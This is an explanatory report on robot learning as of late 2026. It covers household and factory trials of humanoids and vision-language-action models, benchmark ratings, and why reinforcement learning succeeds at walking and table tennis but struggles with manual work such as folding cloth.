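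Robots are closer to doing the washing-up on their own. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes a humanoid that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. Figure did not publish an error rate or the number of attempts behind the video. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the same model, using touch sensors and cameras in the robot's hands, can also do finer tasks such as picking out single pills. But Rivière and Denain noted that the robot in the dishwasher demonstration moved plates, bowls and glasses but no forks or knives.

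### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In February, hardly any company had measured how well its robots worked in new places. Figure tested this in the summer of 2026 with Helix 2.5, the successor to the dishwasher model, and published the results on 17 September. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), called work in unseen places "the holy grail for robotics". The company rented 30 homes around San Francisco and had a humanoid work in them without first collecting any data there.

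腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese report, describes how Figure tested its robot on three chores: putting 13 to 15 toys away, making a bed, and folding towels into a basket. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore without any safety intervention by a person. Figure used one version of the model for each chore and did not adjust it between homes. The houses, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but it had practised all three chores elsewhere, so the test did not show whether it could handle new tasks.

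The robot, running Figure's Helix 2.5 model, succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A second model with the same design and chore training data succeeded in only 9%. The only difference was that Helix 2.5 had first learned from Index, Figure's very large collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities.

This is strong evidence that recordings of people can help a robot, because Figure changed nothing else. It is weaker evidence that Index beats the usual approach, because the 9% model had no pretraining. Developers normally start from a model pretrained on images and text, as Figure did with Helix 02. Figure's only comparison with Helix 02 is indirect. Helix 2.5 used half as much chore data and had the same success rate in homes where it had not trained as Helix 02 had at a single site where it had trained.

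The robot is also slow with cloth. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) timed a demonstration in which the robot took over five minutes to fold four towels, though it tidied a room in about a minute and a half. When it failed to grasp the last toy, it tried again from another angle.

Figure's robot would still leave the chore unfinished almost half the time. Rivière and Denain think a robot would need a success rate above 90% on laundry and cleaning to open up a large consumer market, even at about $20,000. In April, Ticong (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* that robots failed about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index. The two results don't show that the failure rate halved by September, because Figure chose three chores and trained its robot to do them.

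### Gemini Robotics 2.5 and the car line

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model on 10 November. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks, and the results ranged widely even among simple ones. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists several, with the earlier model's success rate for comparison:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
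|---|---|---|
| Serving pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a hanging cup down and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

Trousers turned out to be much harder than tongs, which were expected to be difficult because using a tool takes more skill than gripping something directly. However, Physical Intelligence had already reported a score of 75% on jeans under its own test conditions. The model works 20 to 30% faster than its predecessor, and Google reports that it moves more safely around people.

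Google, the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz then tried the model on working car production lines. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid moved metal brackets from bins of loose parts into containers, in the order the line would need them. A separate model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model a lot, and that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line.

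凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) names the plants, Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany, and notes that Google didn't report how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included, or how fast the line was running. Without the number of attempts, nobody can tell how much chance affected the 96%. Google also doesn't specify in its summary whether an attempt means one bracket or a full container. If it means one bracket, the robot would fill a container of ten correctly only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰), so somebody would have to check every container.

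### Language models that write robot code

Vision-language-action models turn camera images directly into movements. General language models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, can instead control a robot by writing a program, running it on the robot, looking at the result and revising the program.

Researchers at Harvard, Nvidia and other institutions built RAX, a system in which a language model writes programs to control a robot. The model gets an instruction, sometimes a few pictures of the goal, and a limited number of attempts. 智东西's *清华姚班、哈佛学霸，让机器人自己写代码、练技能，终于不用人手把手带了* (2026) describes how RAX learned to put a banana in an air fryer. It needed 44 minutes and 23 scripts, mostly for analysing images from a depth camera, before it first grasped the handle. After it had worked out how to open the drawer, put the banana in and close it again, it saved the whole sequence as a program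 that the robot could run quickly. RAX stored what it learned in a folder of programs and notes, without changing the language model, and nobody had to demonstrate anything by teleoperation.

Language models can also supervise a robot's vision-language-action model. Anthropic found that its newer models are better at spotting when a proposed movement will fail. The robot still did slightly better without this supervision on most manipulation tasks, but the best language models helped on tasks that it could not do alone.

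Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks both kinds of policy in one table, the Robot Intelligence Index. As of 23 November, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first and Claude Fable 5.2 second, ahead of every model built specifically for robots.

The index works much like a chess rating. It compares the scores of policies on the same benchmarks and gives each policy a rating R, so that the odds of policy A outscoring policy B are

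odds = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400)

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of about 120 points means 2 to 1. Physical Intelligence's π0, the best policy of October 2024, has a rating of about 1,250. GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2,051, about 800 points higher, so its odds of outscoring π0 are about 100 to 1.

*How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that ratings of this sort suit robots because every trial takes time on expensive hardware, and a tournament needs fewer trials. The ratings are also open to abuse. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that in RoboArena, a separate ranking in which volunteers judge pairs of policies, some teams signed up as judges and then often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. Odds of 100 to 1 mean only that one policy nearly always scores higher than the other, and both scores could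 be low.

Robots still fail to finish most of the hardest benchmark tasks on their own. 模速空间's *模速WOW时刻* (2026) describes RoboDojo as a benchmark that tests long plans, memory, unfamiliar arrangements of objects and contact accurate to less than a millimetre. On RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots, the best language model fully finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. Systems also had room for improvement in an October contest on a related version, RoboDojo-Agent, where GPT-6 Astra scored 28.97 and the leading system 46.58, according to 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆*.

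Playground makes two projections for late 2027. If the pace since September continues, the top system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, in about 3 minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter of them, about 2.5 times faster and cheaper than now.

The lower prices come almost entirely from higher success rates. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each success costs $115, a single attempt costs about $11.50 and takes 3 minutes. If nine in ten succeed, the cost per success falls to about $13, even at the same price per attempt. Both projections therefore assume little improvement in the price or speed of each attempt, and depend mainly on how quickly the success rate rises.

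The faster projection is poorly supported. Since September, the leader's odds against π0 have doubled about every five weeks on Playground's fitted curve, a rate that would multiply them by more than 1,300 in a year. From October 2024 to November 2026, including this autumn's jump, they rose by a factor of only about 100. The recent curve also depends heavily on two releases. The leaders' odds stayed near 20 to 1 from late August to early November, and then Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points within eight days. Models built for robots have stayed on the slower trend.

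Even the slower trend, in which the odds double every five months (about fivefold a year), may be too optimistic, because they rose only 2.4 times in the 12 months to August 2026. But progress could also be faster, because something seems to have changed in the autumn. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above what its coding scores would predict, and Playground suspects that developers have begun to train language models specifically to use robots. On five benchmarks, the top policy now succeeds at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. That share had risen only 8 percentage points in the year before that. If this training has only just begun, a forecast of a quarter of the hardest tasks by late 2027 could easily be too low. But reaching nine in ten would require many more jumps like November's, and two releases are too few to show that such jumps will continue.

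### Humanoids in factories

Most robots that work on their own do not look like people. In industry, a fixed arm or a wheeled machine usually suits the task better than a humanoid and doesn't have to balance. Humanoids are attractive mainly because they could, in principle, use the tools, stairs and workbenches that people already have.

The Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot had shipped the most humanoids as of April 2026, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*. The research firm Omdia estimated that all manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. Even if the 2026 total is several times higher, it will be small next to the about 600,000 industrial robots that factories install each year. Shipments are also a poor measure of how much work humanoids do, since Unitree sells many of its machines to universities and laboratories.

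The humanoid robots that do useful work today mostly repeat one task. Agility Robotics' Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic totes for the logistics company GXO by April, under a paid contract. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a Figure 02 loaded over 90,000 parts in an 11-month trial that ended in 2025. Sacra's *Figure AI* describes daily ten-hour shifts but gives a total of just over 1,250 running hours, which is about 125 full shifts, or roughly half the weekdays in 11 months. The robot averaged one part every 50 seconds while running.

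Executives whose companies sell humanoids, or the chips inside them, expect much more. In April 2024, Elon Musk said that Tesla might be able to sell its Optimus robot to outside customers by the end of 2025. In January 2026, he said sales to the public would begin by the end of 2027, two years later than his earlier target. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March 2025 that humanoids would be in wide use in factories in less than five years. For that to happen, humanoids will have to learn new tasks much faster than they do now, or manufacturers will have to find many places where moving one kind of part all day is worth the price of a robot.

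## Where has reinforcement learning worked on robots?

Reinforcement learning's clearest successes on real robots are in walking, drone racing, table tennis and turning a cube in a robot hand. It is also a large part of why a humanoid that spends all day moving one kind of tote may still balance very well. In almost all of these cases, engineers train a policy on simulated robots, vary the simulation at random so that the policy can't depend on its details, and then run the policy on a real machine, usually with no further training.

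### Four thousand robots learning to walk

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. Training took less than 20 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 12 to 120 hours for earlier policies for rough ground.

The simulator ran 4,096 copies of the robot at once. Each copy walked for 24 time steps, or about half a second at 50 steps a second. The training program used all 98,304 steps to update the policy, and repeated this cycle 1,500 times. The total was roughly 147 million steps, or 34 days of walking for a single robot.

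The robots began on easy terrain. A robot that crossed its square started the next attempt on a harder one, but it went back a level if it covered less than half the distance it should have. Steps on the stairs increased from 5 to 20 centimetres high as the levels got harder.

A reward of 1 for reaching the far side and 0 for everything else would have taught these robots very little, because a robot that moves its legs at random almost never climbs a staircase. Rudin and colleagues used a *shaped* reward instead, which gives partial credit at every step. It has nine terms:

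| Term | What the robot gains or loses | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | Gains up to 1 for matching the commanded speed and direction | 1 |
| Turning speed | Gains up to 1 for matching the commanded turn | 0.5 |
| Bouncing | Loses the square of its vertical speed | 4 |
| Tilting | Loses the square of the speed at which its body rolls and pitches | 0.05 |
| Joint motion | Loses the squares of its joints' speeds and accelerations | 0.001 |
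| Motor effort | Loses the square of the turning force at its joints | 0.00002 |
| Jerky commands | Loses the square of how fast the joints' target positions change | 0.25 |
| Collisions | Loses 1 for each knee or shank that touches something, or foot that hits a wall | 0.001 |
| Long steps | Gains each foot's time in the air, minus half a second | 2 |

The program multiplies each term by its weight and by the length of a time step, and adds up the results. For the first two terms, the gain is

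exp(−error² / 0.25)

where the error is the difference between the commanded speed and the actual one. Suppose the command is to walk forward at 1 metre per second. A robot that does so gains 1, a robot moving at half that speed gains 0.37, and one standing still gains 0.02. So even a clumsy shuffle in the right direction pays better than standing still, and the policy can improve from there. A robot that bounces up and down at half a metre per second loses 4 × 0.25 = 1, which cancels everything it gained by walking at the right speed.

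The table doesn't specify the order in which the robot should lift its feet. The policy always settled on a trot, but some versions dragged a leg or held the body oddly high. The researchers had to design the reward partly by trial and error, adjusting its weights until they had a policy fit for the real robot. To get a two-legged robot walking in the same simulator, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot.

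### Small steps with PPO

Policy-gradient methods update the policy after each batch by making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The expectation comes from a second network, the *critic*, which learns to predict the return from each state. The *advantage* A of an action is how much better the result was than this prediction.

The danger is changing too much at once. A large update based on one batch can ruin the policy, and the ruined policy then collects the next batch. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI, removes the incentive for large changes. It adjusts the policy to maximise the average, over all the actions in the batch, of

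min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

Here r is the new policy's probability of choosing the action divided by the old policy's. The clip function keeps r within a narrow range, from 0.8 to 1.2 if ε is 0.2.

For example, suppose the old policy chooses a certain movement 10% of the time, and the movement's advantage is 2. Raising the probability to 12% increases the value of the formula from 2 to 2.4. Raising it to 15% still gives 2.4, so going past 12% gains nothing on this batch. If the advantage were −2 instead, lowering the probability below 8% would bring no further benefit. But if an update raised the probability to 15%, the minimum would keep the full penalty of −3.

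Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the PPO formula on seven simulated control tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping, and ε set to 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping, it was −0.39, worse than acting at random, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

### Getting out of the simulator

No simulator matches a real robot exactly. *Domain randomisation* deals with this by giving each simulated robot slightly different physics, so that the policy has to work across a range of conditions, which should ideally include the real ones. Rudin and colleagues varied the friction of the ground, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed each robot every ten seconds. *HuMiT* (2026), which trains a humanoid to follow a person's movements, also varies the mass of the robot's limbs and how strongly its motors respond.

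Some differences between the simulator and the real robot are better measured than guessed. For example, real motors react slightly late. In *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) modelled how each joint of their robot responds, including the delay, and put these models into the simulator.

The best direct evidence for randomisation comes from a vision system. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network on computer-generated pictures to estimate which way a cube was facing. Without random variation in the pictures, its error was about 4° in simulation and 129° with a real cube. Random variation raised the simulation error slightly, to 6.5°, but cut the error with a real cube to 7.8°, making the network usable outside the simulator.

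A walking robot has a further problem, which is that it cannot directly sense the friction under its feet or the shape of the ground beneath snow. The simulator has all this information. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, used it to train two policies, one after the other:

1. The *teacher* receives the exact height of the ground around each foot, the contact forces and the friction. It learns by reinforcement learning (here with an older relative of PPO).
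2. The *student* receives only what the real robot can measure, which is the recent history of its joint sensors and motion sensor. It controls the simulated robot, and learns to choose the action that the teacher would have chosen in each state it gets into.

The student can partly infer the information it isn't given. For example, if a foot stops too early, it has probably hit something. When Lee and colleagues tried to train such a policy by reinforcement learning without a teacher, it failed to learn to walk in a reasonable time. Still, a teacher may choose actions that only make sense with information the student lacks. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), on humanoids with extra limbs, reduces this problem by training both policies at the same time, so that the teacher is also trained in the situations the student gets into.

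Lee and colleagues simulated only rigid ground, but their real robots walked through mud, snow, rubble, undergrowth and running water. Two of them completed four 60-minute missions in an underground contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the walking policy never failed. However, the policy could not see the ground ahead, so it would have followed a command to walk off a cliff.

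In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the student a terrain map with deliberate errors and gaps, so that it learned when to rely on the map and when to feel its way. They took ANYmal on a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in Switzerland, which it finished in 78 minutes without falling. A hiking planner suggests 76 minutes for people. The robot stopped only for a battery change and to have a detached shoe fixed.

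### Drones and cubes, 2018 to 2023

In June 2022, the racing drone Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, and its developers published the results in 2023. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) describes making the simulator more accurate as a key to this. Swift's developers used real flight data to model the errors in the simulated flight and perception, then corrected the simulation for them. A later study by the same group found that reinforcement learning had an advantage over conventional control because it could optimise the race as a whole. Conventional controllers usually follow a path planned by a separate program, although they follow such paths more closely than learned policies do. The learned racing policies were still less robust than human pilots, which limited the conditions in which they could fly. Researchers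 have since tried to make them more robust by combining them with conventional predictive control.

OpenAI first trained a robot hand to turn a block. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), the five-fingered hand had to turn the block to one target orientation after another until it dropped the block, took longer than 80 seconds to reach a target, or had 50 successes in a row. A turn counted as a success if the block came within 0.4 radians (23°) of the target. The policy reached a median of 50 consecutive successes in simulation and 13 on the real hand, where ten trials ranged from 1 to 50.

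A year later, Akkaya and colleagues automated the randomisation. Their program widened the range of simulated conditions whenever the policy could cope with the current one. They compared the resulting policy with one trained for the same amount on ranges that people had chosen. The two scored about the same in simulation, with averages of 40.5 and 42.5. On the real hand, the policy with automatic randomisation reached a median of 11.5, and the other managed 1. A version of the automatic policy with much more training reached 42. A good score in simulation may therefore be almost no guide to how a policy will perform on the real robot.

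The 2018 policy was fragile. When the team reran it after changing the hand and the equipment around it, its median fell from 13 to 2.

The same hand became famous for solving a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program worked out the moves, and the policy had to carry them out by flipping the cube and turning its top face. Training the policy took about 13,000 years of simulated experience, collected over several months on 920 computers and 64 graphics cards. The hand solved a fully scrambled cube only about one time in five, and in most experiments the cube contained sensors that measured the angles of its faces.

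Later, the hand in *DeXtreme* (2022) turned a block in an open laboratory, whereas OpenAI's hand had worked inside a cage of cameras. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) repeated the task on a low-cost hand but describes the results only as early signs of robustness, because the cube sometimes got wedged between the fingers and the palm and the policy stalled. Other hands have learned to rotate unfamiliar objects, even while facing downwards. Turning a cube has little practical use by itself, though, and Tang and colleagues note that combining such skills with tool use was still an open problem.

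### Whole bodies and table tennis in 2025 and 2026

Humanoids have improved a great deal recently, partly because researchers found a more general reward. They record a person moving, convert the recording to the robot's proportions, and reward the policy for staying close to it, so they don't have to write separate reward terms for each skill. In *HuMiT*, the reward depends on how closely the positions, angles and speeds of the robot's body parts match the recording at every moment, so the same reward function can be used for a dance and a squat.

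By October 2026, reinforcement learning had produced high-speed sprinting and sharp cornering on a full-sized humanoid (*Push the Limit*, 2026). *Reflex* (2026) cites work from the same year on parkour and ladder climbing, in which the humanoid perceives the obstacles itself. But *CEER* (2026) observes that most such research still prioritizes faithful, expressive movement over tasks with a lot of physical contact. Learning to copy a person's movements does not necessarily teach a robot to handle contact, such as keeping hold of a box while lifting it.

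Table tennis is the most impressive case, because the robot faces an opponent who is trying to beat it. Google DeepMind trained a six-jointed arm to play at what *Diff-Muscle* (2026) calls human level, using one policy to choose among several learned strokes. *HITTER* (2025) trained a humanoid to rally, and *From Hitter to Player* (2026) extended this to competitive play by separating strategy from body control.

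The strongest robot table tennis player is Sony AI's Ace, an arm with eight joints that can swing a racket at 22 metres per second. Nature Asia reported that in April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) describes a second series, played between February and April 2026, in which Ace beat seven of eight professionals at least once. They included Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world rankings, and Miu Hirano, a former world number five. Hirano said that in a steady rally "the robot doesn't make any mistakes at all", and guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

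These results warrant some caution because five of the nine sessions were internal assessments without outside umpires, and the professionals had not encountered Ace before their first matches. Ace also lost every match against one man and won only a third of its matches against another.

Both the reinforcement learning and the robot itself improved over the year. The team enlarged the policy and added a reward for moving into position early. They also fitted stronger motors, removed over 4 kilograms, and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds. Ace's serves came from a separate search program, and the team discarded the ones that failed on the real robot. They also needed match data to correct the simulated flight and bounce of the ball, and to learn what shots professionals play. However long Ace trained in simulation, it could practise against better players'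 shots only after it had played them.

### From the laboratory to products

Tang and colleagues graded published work on six levels, from simulation only (level 0), through laboratory tests (1 and 2) and real-world tests (3 and 4), to commercial products (5). The grades are rough, because many papers describe just one real-world trial. The areas differed widely in 2024:

| Skill | How far it had come | What held it back |
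|---|---|---|
| Walking on four legs | Commercial robots for inspection, delivery and rescue | Combining walking with other tasks |
| Walking on two legs | Varied ground, indoors and outdoors | Less stable bodies and expensive hardware |
| Flying drones | Mostly indoor tests without obstacles | Small errors can cause a crash |
| Grasping | Reported use in warehouses | Adjusting the grip continuously by sight |
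| Assembly | Some notable successes, but no wide industrial use | Precision, and the variety of parts |
| Picking and placing anything, anywhere | Research prototypes | New objects and new tasks |
| Physical work with people | Simple tasks | The cost of realistic practice with people |

The second row is already out of date, because robots sprinted and climbed ladders in 2026. Reinforcement learning for city driving had been tried only in simulation and tightly confined field tests, so the driverless taxis already carrying passengers in 2024 probably relied little on it.

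Even where reinforcement learning has succeeded commercially, it handles only part of a task. In an inspection robot, the learned policy controls the legs, a person or a separate navigation program directs the robot, and something else has to read the gauges.

### What the successes have in common

Contact in these tasks is mostly simple or brief. A drone in flight touches nothing. A walking robot touches the ground with a few small feet, and training on hard ground prepared it well enough for mud. A racket touches the ball for an instant, so Sony could describe the physics of a rally with three models, for the air, the table and the racket. The cube is the exception, because several fingers press on it and slide over it the whole time. Learning to handle it also took by far the most computing, partly because the software of 2019 was slower, and the resulting skill was among the least reliable.

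A computer can also calculate the reward at every step, because the simulator tracks the robot's speed, the drone's distance from the next gate and where the ball lands. Tang and colleagues found that in manipulation, too, the approach worked best where engineers could list the tasks and write a detailed reward in advance, which is rarely possible for work done by hand.

Simulation matters because learning takes so much practice. *Biologically Inspired Event-Based Perception and Sample-Efficient Learning for High-Speed Table Tennis Robots* (2026) reports that two earlier systems needed about 50,000 and 200,000 interactions to learn to return a ball accurately. At one ball every five seconds, a real robot would need about 3 and 12 days of nonstop practice, respectively. The amount varies, and *HITTER* cites a robot that learned to rally from scratch in under 200 trials. But only simulation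 could give a robot hand 13,000 years of practice with a cube, or let 4,096 robots fall down stairs as they learned.

Finally, small errors seldom matter much in these tasks. A foot can land a few centimetres from the ideal spot, and the next step makes up for it. The block could be 23° off and still count as correct. Table tennis demands far more precision, but a miss loses only one point. When Ace wins a game 11–7, it has lost 39% of the points. That is good enough to beat a professional, whereas a warehouse robot that fails on even 1% of its picks needs someone nearby.

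## Why is reinforcement learning weak at work done by hand?

It is usually impractical for a real robot to learn manual work, such as folding a shirt, by trial and error alone. Walking is easier to learn because the robot touches the ground only briefly, a simulator can calculate its reward at every step, and simulated ground is close enough to real ground. Folding a shirt has none of these advantages. Reinforcement learning has still helped robots do such work. In 2025, Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose robot models, used it to train separate policies for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. Each policy specialised in one task and started from a general model that had already learned from demonstrations.

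### Sixty-nine days for one success

Suppose a robot arm needs five moves to plug in a lamp: grip the plug, lift it, carry it to the socket, line it up and push. If it moves at random and gets each move right one time in ten, its chance of completing all five is

p = (1/10)⁵ = 1/100,000

If a robot makes one attempt a minute, and each attempt has a probability p = 1/100,000 of succeeding, its first success will take 100,000 minutes on average, or about 69 days of nonstop work. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 37% after 69 days. To be 95% sure of at least one success, the robot would need about 300,000 attempts, or 208 days.

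The robot learns almost nothing before its first success. If the only reward is for a finished insertion, every failed attempt has a return of 0, however close the plug came. No action looks better than any other, so the algorithm has no basis for changing the policy. A hundred robots would cut the wait for a first success to 17 hours, but someone would have to buy and maintain them. Engineers have three cheaper ways to shorten the wait.

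Demonstrations give the robot a better starting point. If a policy that copies people gets each of five moves right half the time, it completes one attempt in 32, so its first success comes after about half an hour. But two hundred demonstrations at a minute each take an operator more than three hours, and they cover only one kind of plug and socket.

A shaped reward gives the robot credit for each finished move, so it can master gripping before it has to lift. Say the first four moves take 1,000 attempts each to master, and the robot then completes the fifth by chance within about ten. At one minute per attempt, the first complete insertion comes after 4,010 minutes, just under three days. The engineer needs sensors that can detect when each move is finished, and must avoid rewarding the wrong thing. Suppose the robot receives 0.1 for every action during which the plug touches the socket,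 and 1 for pushing it in, which ends the attempt. With two actions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, holding the plug against the socket for a minute has a return of about 7, so the robot would learn to keep holding it there instead of pushing it in.

Simulation allows more attempts. With 4,096 simulated arms, 100,000 one-minute attempts take 24 minutes, even if the simulator runs no faster than real time. But the robot learns the simulator's physics, including its mistakes.

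### Breakage and resets

Trial and error on a real robot also breaks things. If one attempt in 1,000 damages a finger, a plug or a socket, 100,000 attempts will lead to about 100 repairs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Most robot hands are still parallel grippers, a mid-1960s design with two fingers that move together and apart.

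Most developers avoid the problem by using those grippers. Physical Intelligence had them on every robot arm in its tests of π0.7, the general model it released in April 2026. Such a gripper is sturdy and can fold a towel, but it cannot roll a screw between its fingertips.

After each attempt, someone has to reset the scene. If the robot is learning to plug something in, they can quickly pull the plug out. If it is learning to fold a shirt, they have to shake the shirt out and drop it in a new heap, because a robot that always starts from the same heap may learn to fold only from that one. Other work can't be undone. Physical Intelligence's robots slice zucchini, for example, and a robot that needed 100,000 attempts to learn this would need a new zucchini for each one.

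In some commercial work, the next job resets the scene. Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, gives the example of Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. In four years its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of robot data, which works out at one parcel every seven seconds. The machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps. However, a robot can practise this way only once it is good enough for a customer to use.

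### Is this shirt folded well?

A computer has to recognise a good fold before it can reward one. A camera could measure how closely the shirt's outline matches a rectangle, but a shirt with a sleeve crumpled inside would also score well, so this reward would not train the robot to straighten the sleeve.

The best current solution is to have people grade the results. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Physical Intelligence did this for its model. People graded recorded attempts from 1 to 5 and marked where the robot had made mistakes. During training, the model received these labels and the length of the attempt, along with the camera images and the instruction, and learned to reproduce the recorded movements. When the robot is put to work, the developers prompt the model for a grade of 5, no mistakes and a fast time. The model can therefore learn from poor attempts without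 imitating them on the job.

The researchers tested the labels on T-shirts and shorts. They trained eight models, with and without labels, on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them. Performance kept improving with labels as they added worse recordings, but the extra data could make the model worse without them.

Grading 100,000 attempts at ten seconds each would take 278 hours, so the method suits a collection of reasonably good recordings much better than raw trial and error. It is also a form of imitation learning. The model can pick out the best behaviour in its data, but someone or something else has to produce that behaviour first.

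### Contact and cloth in a simulator

Simulated practice works for robots that walk or fly, but Goldberg calls it notoriously unreliable for manipulation. When a gripper holds a glass, the two surfaces meet along edges that keep changing, the materials deform very slightly, and friction depends on microscopic roughness. These effects are very hard to measure and even harder to model, so a simulation that looks realistic can still get them wrong. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass.

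Randomising the simulator, which worked so well for walking, only partly helps with work done by hand. It protects a policy against wrong values for things the simulator includes, such as the amount of friction, but much less against effects the simulator leaves out.

Cloth is also hard to handle because its shape varies. A block on a table rests on one of six sides, while a towel can bunch up in countless ways. Newman notes that squishy or floppy materials can also shift suddenly, so the robot has to react at once.

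Physical Intelligence trains its robots on real cloth. The training data for π0.7 came from robots, videos of people and the web, and the published description of that data doesn't mention simulation. Training on real cloth avoids the simulator's errors, but it brings back the slow attempts, the wear and the resets.

### The argument about touch

Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data. Each human fingertip has about 1,000 pressure receptors of four kinds. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes, such as the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. A video of someone's hands records none of these signals, yet in 2025 Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoid robots largely on such videos.

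He describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic. She fumbles repeatedly, cannot pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long to light one.

The films show that touch matters for speed and fluency, although she did eventually light the match. Many robots are also about four times slower than people, so missing touch could account for some of that gap. But the films show only one person, and she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense force with her muscles, while a robot with only cameras can do neither.

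Brooks also argues from history that engineers first put the data for speech recognition, image recognition and language models into a form that preserves what people need, although developers often describe these systems as learning everything from raw data. Speech systems filter sound with methods from telephone engineering. For image networks, engineers copied a structure that neuroscientists had found in the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text already divided into words and parts of words. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, because there is no established way to record it, store it and play it back.

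Many image models after 2020 dropped most of that built-in structure and still learned well from enough data, which weakens the image example. The lack of recordings is a more serious problem, because collecting more video doesn't supply pressure measurements that no one took.

Brooks relies partly on his colleague Benjie Holson, who pointed out that folding towels suits robots because it takes little force, no feeling in the fingers and precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres. But Holson also devised the challenge in which a robot unlocked a door without force sensors, so it is hard to know in advance which tasks require touch. Touch probably helps far more with lighting a match than with turning a key.

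Some researchers are trying to collect the missing data. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group attached a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's, and the wearer feels the forces at the robot's joints. Sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record what they touch, but a person still has to wear the glove for every hour of data.

### Fifteen thousand movements

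Most of π0.7's robots adjust their joints 50 times a second, so a five-minute kitchen task involves 15,000 movements. If the robot gets a reward only at the end, it has to work out which movements earned it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first movement is credited with only 0.99¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the final reward, a decimal point followed by about 65 zeros. A factor of 0.9999 raises this to 0.22, but the robot still has only one number for judging 15,000 movements. If it fails because it closed a drawer too early in the first minute, the low reward also counts against everything it did well afterwards.

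Developers make the problem smaller by giving the robot fewer, larger decisions. π0.7 predicts 50 movements at a time and carries out 15 or 25 of them before it looks again. At 25, it makes 600 decisions in the five minutes. A second model can also break the task into steps such as "open the air fryer". This partly addresses another of Brooks's criticisms, that policies go straight from what the robot senses to its next action, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use their senses to adjust it.

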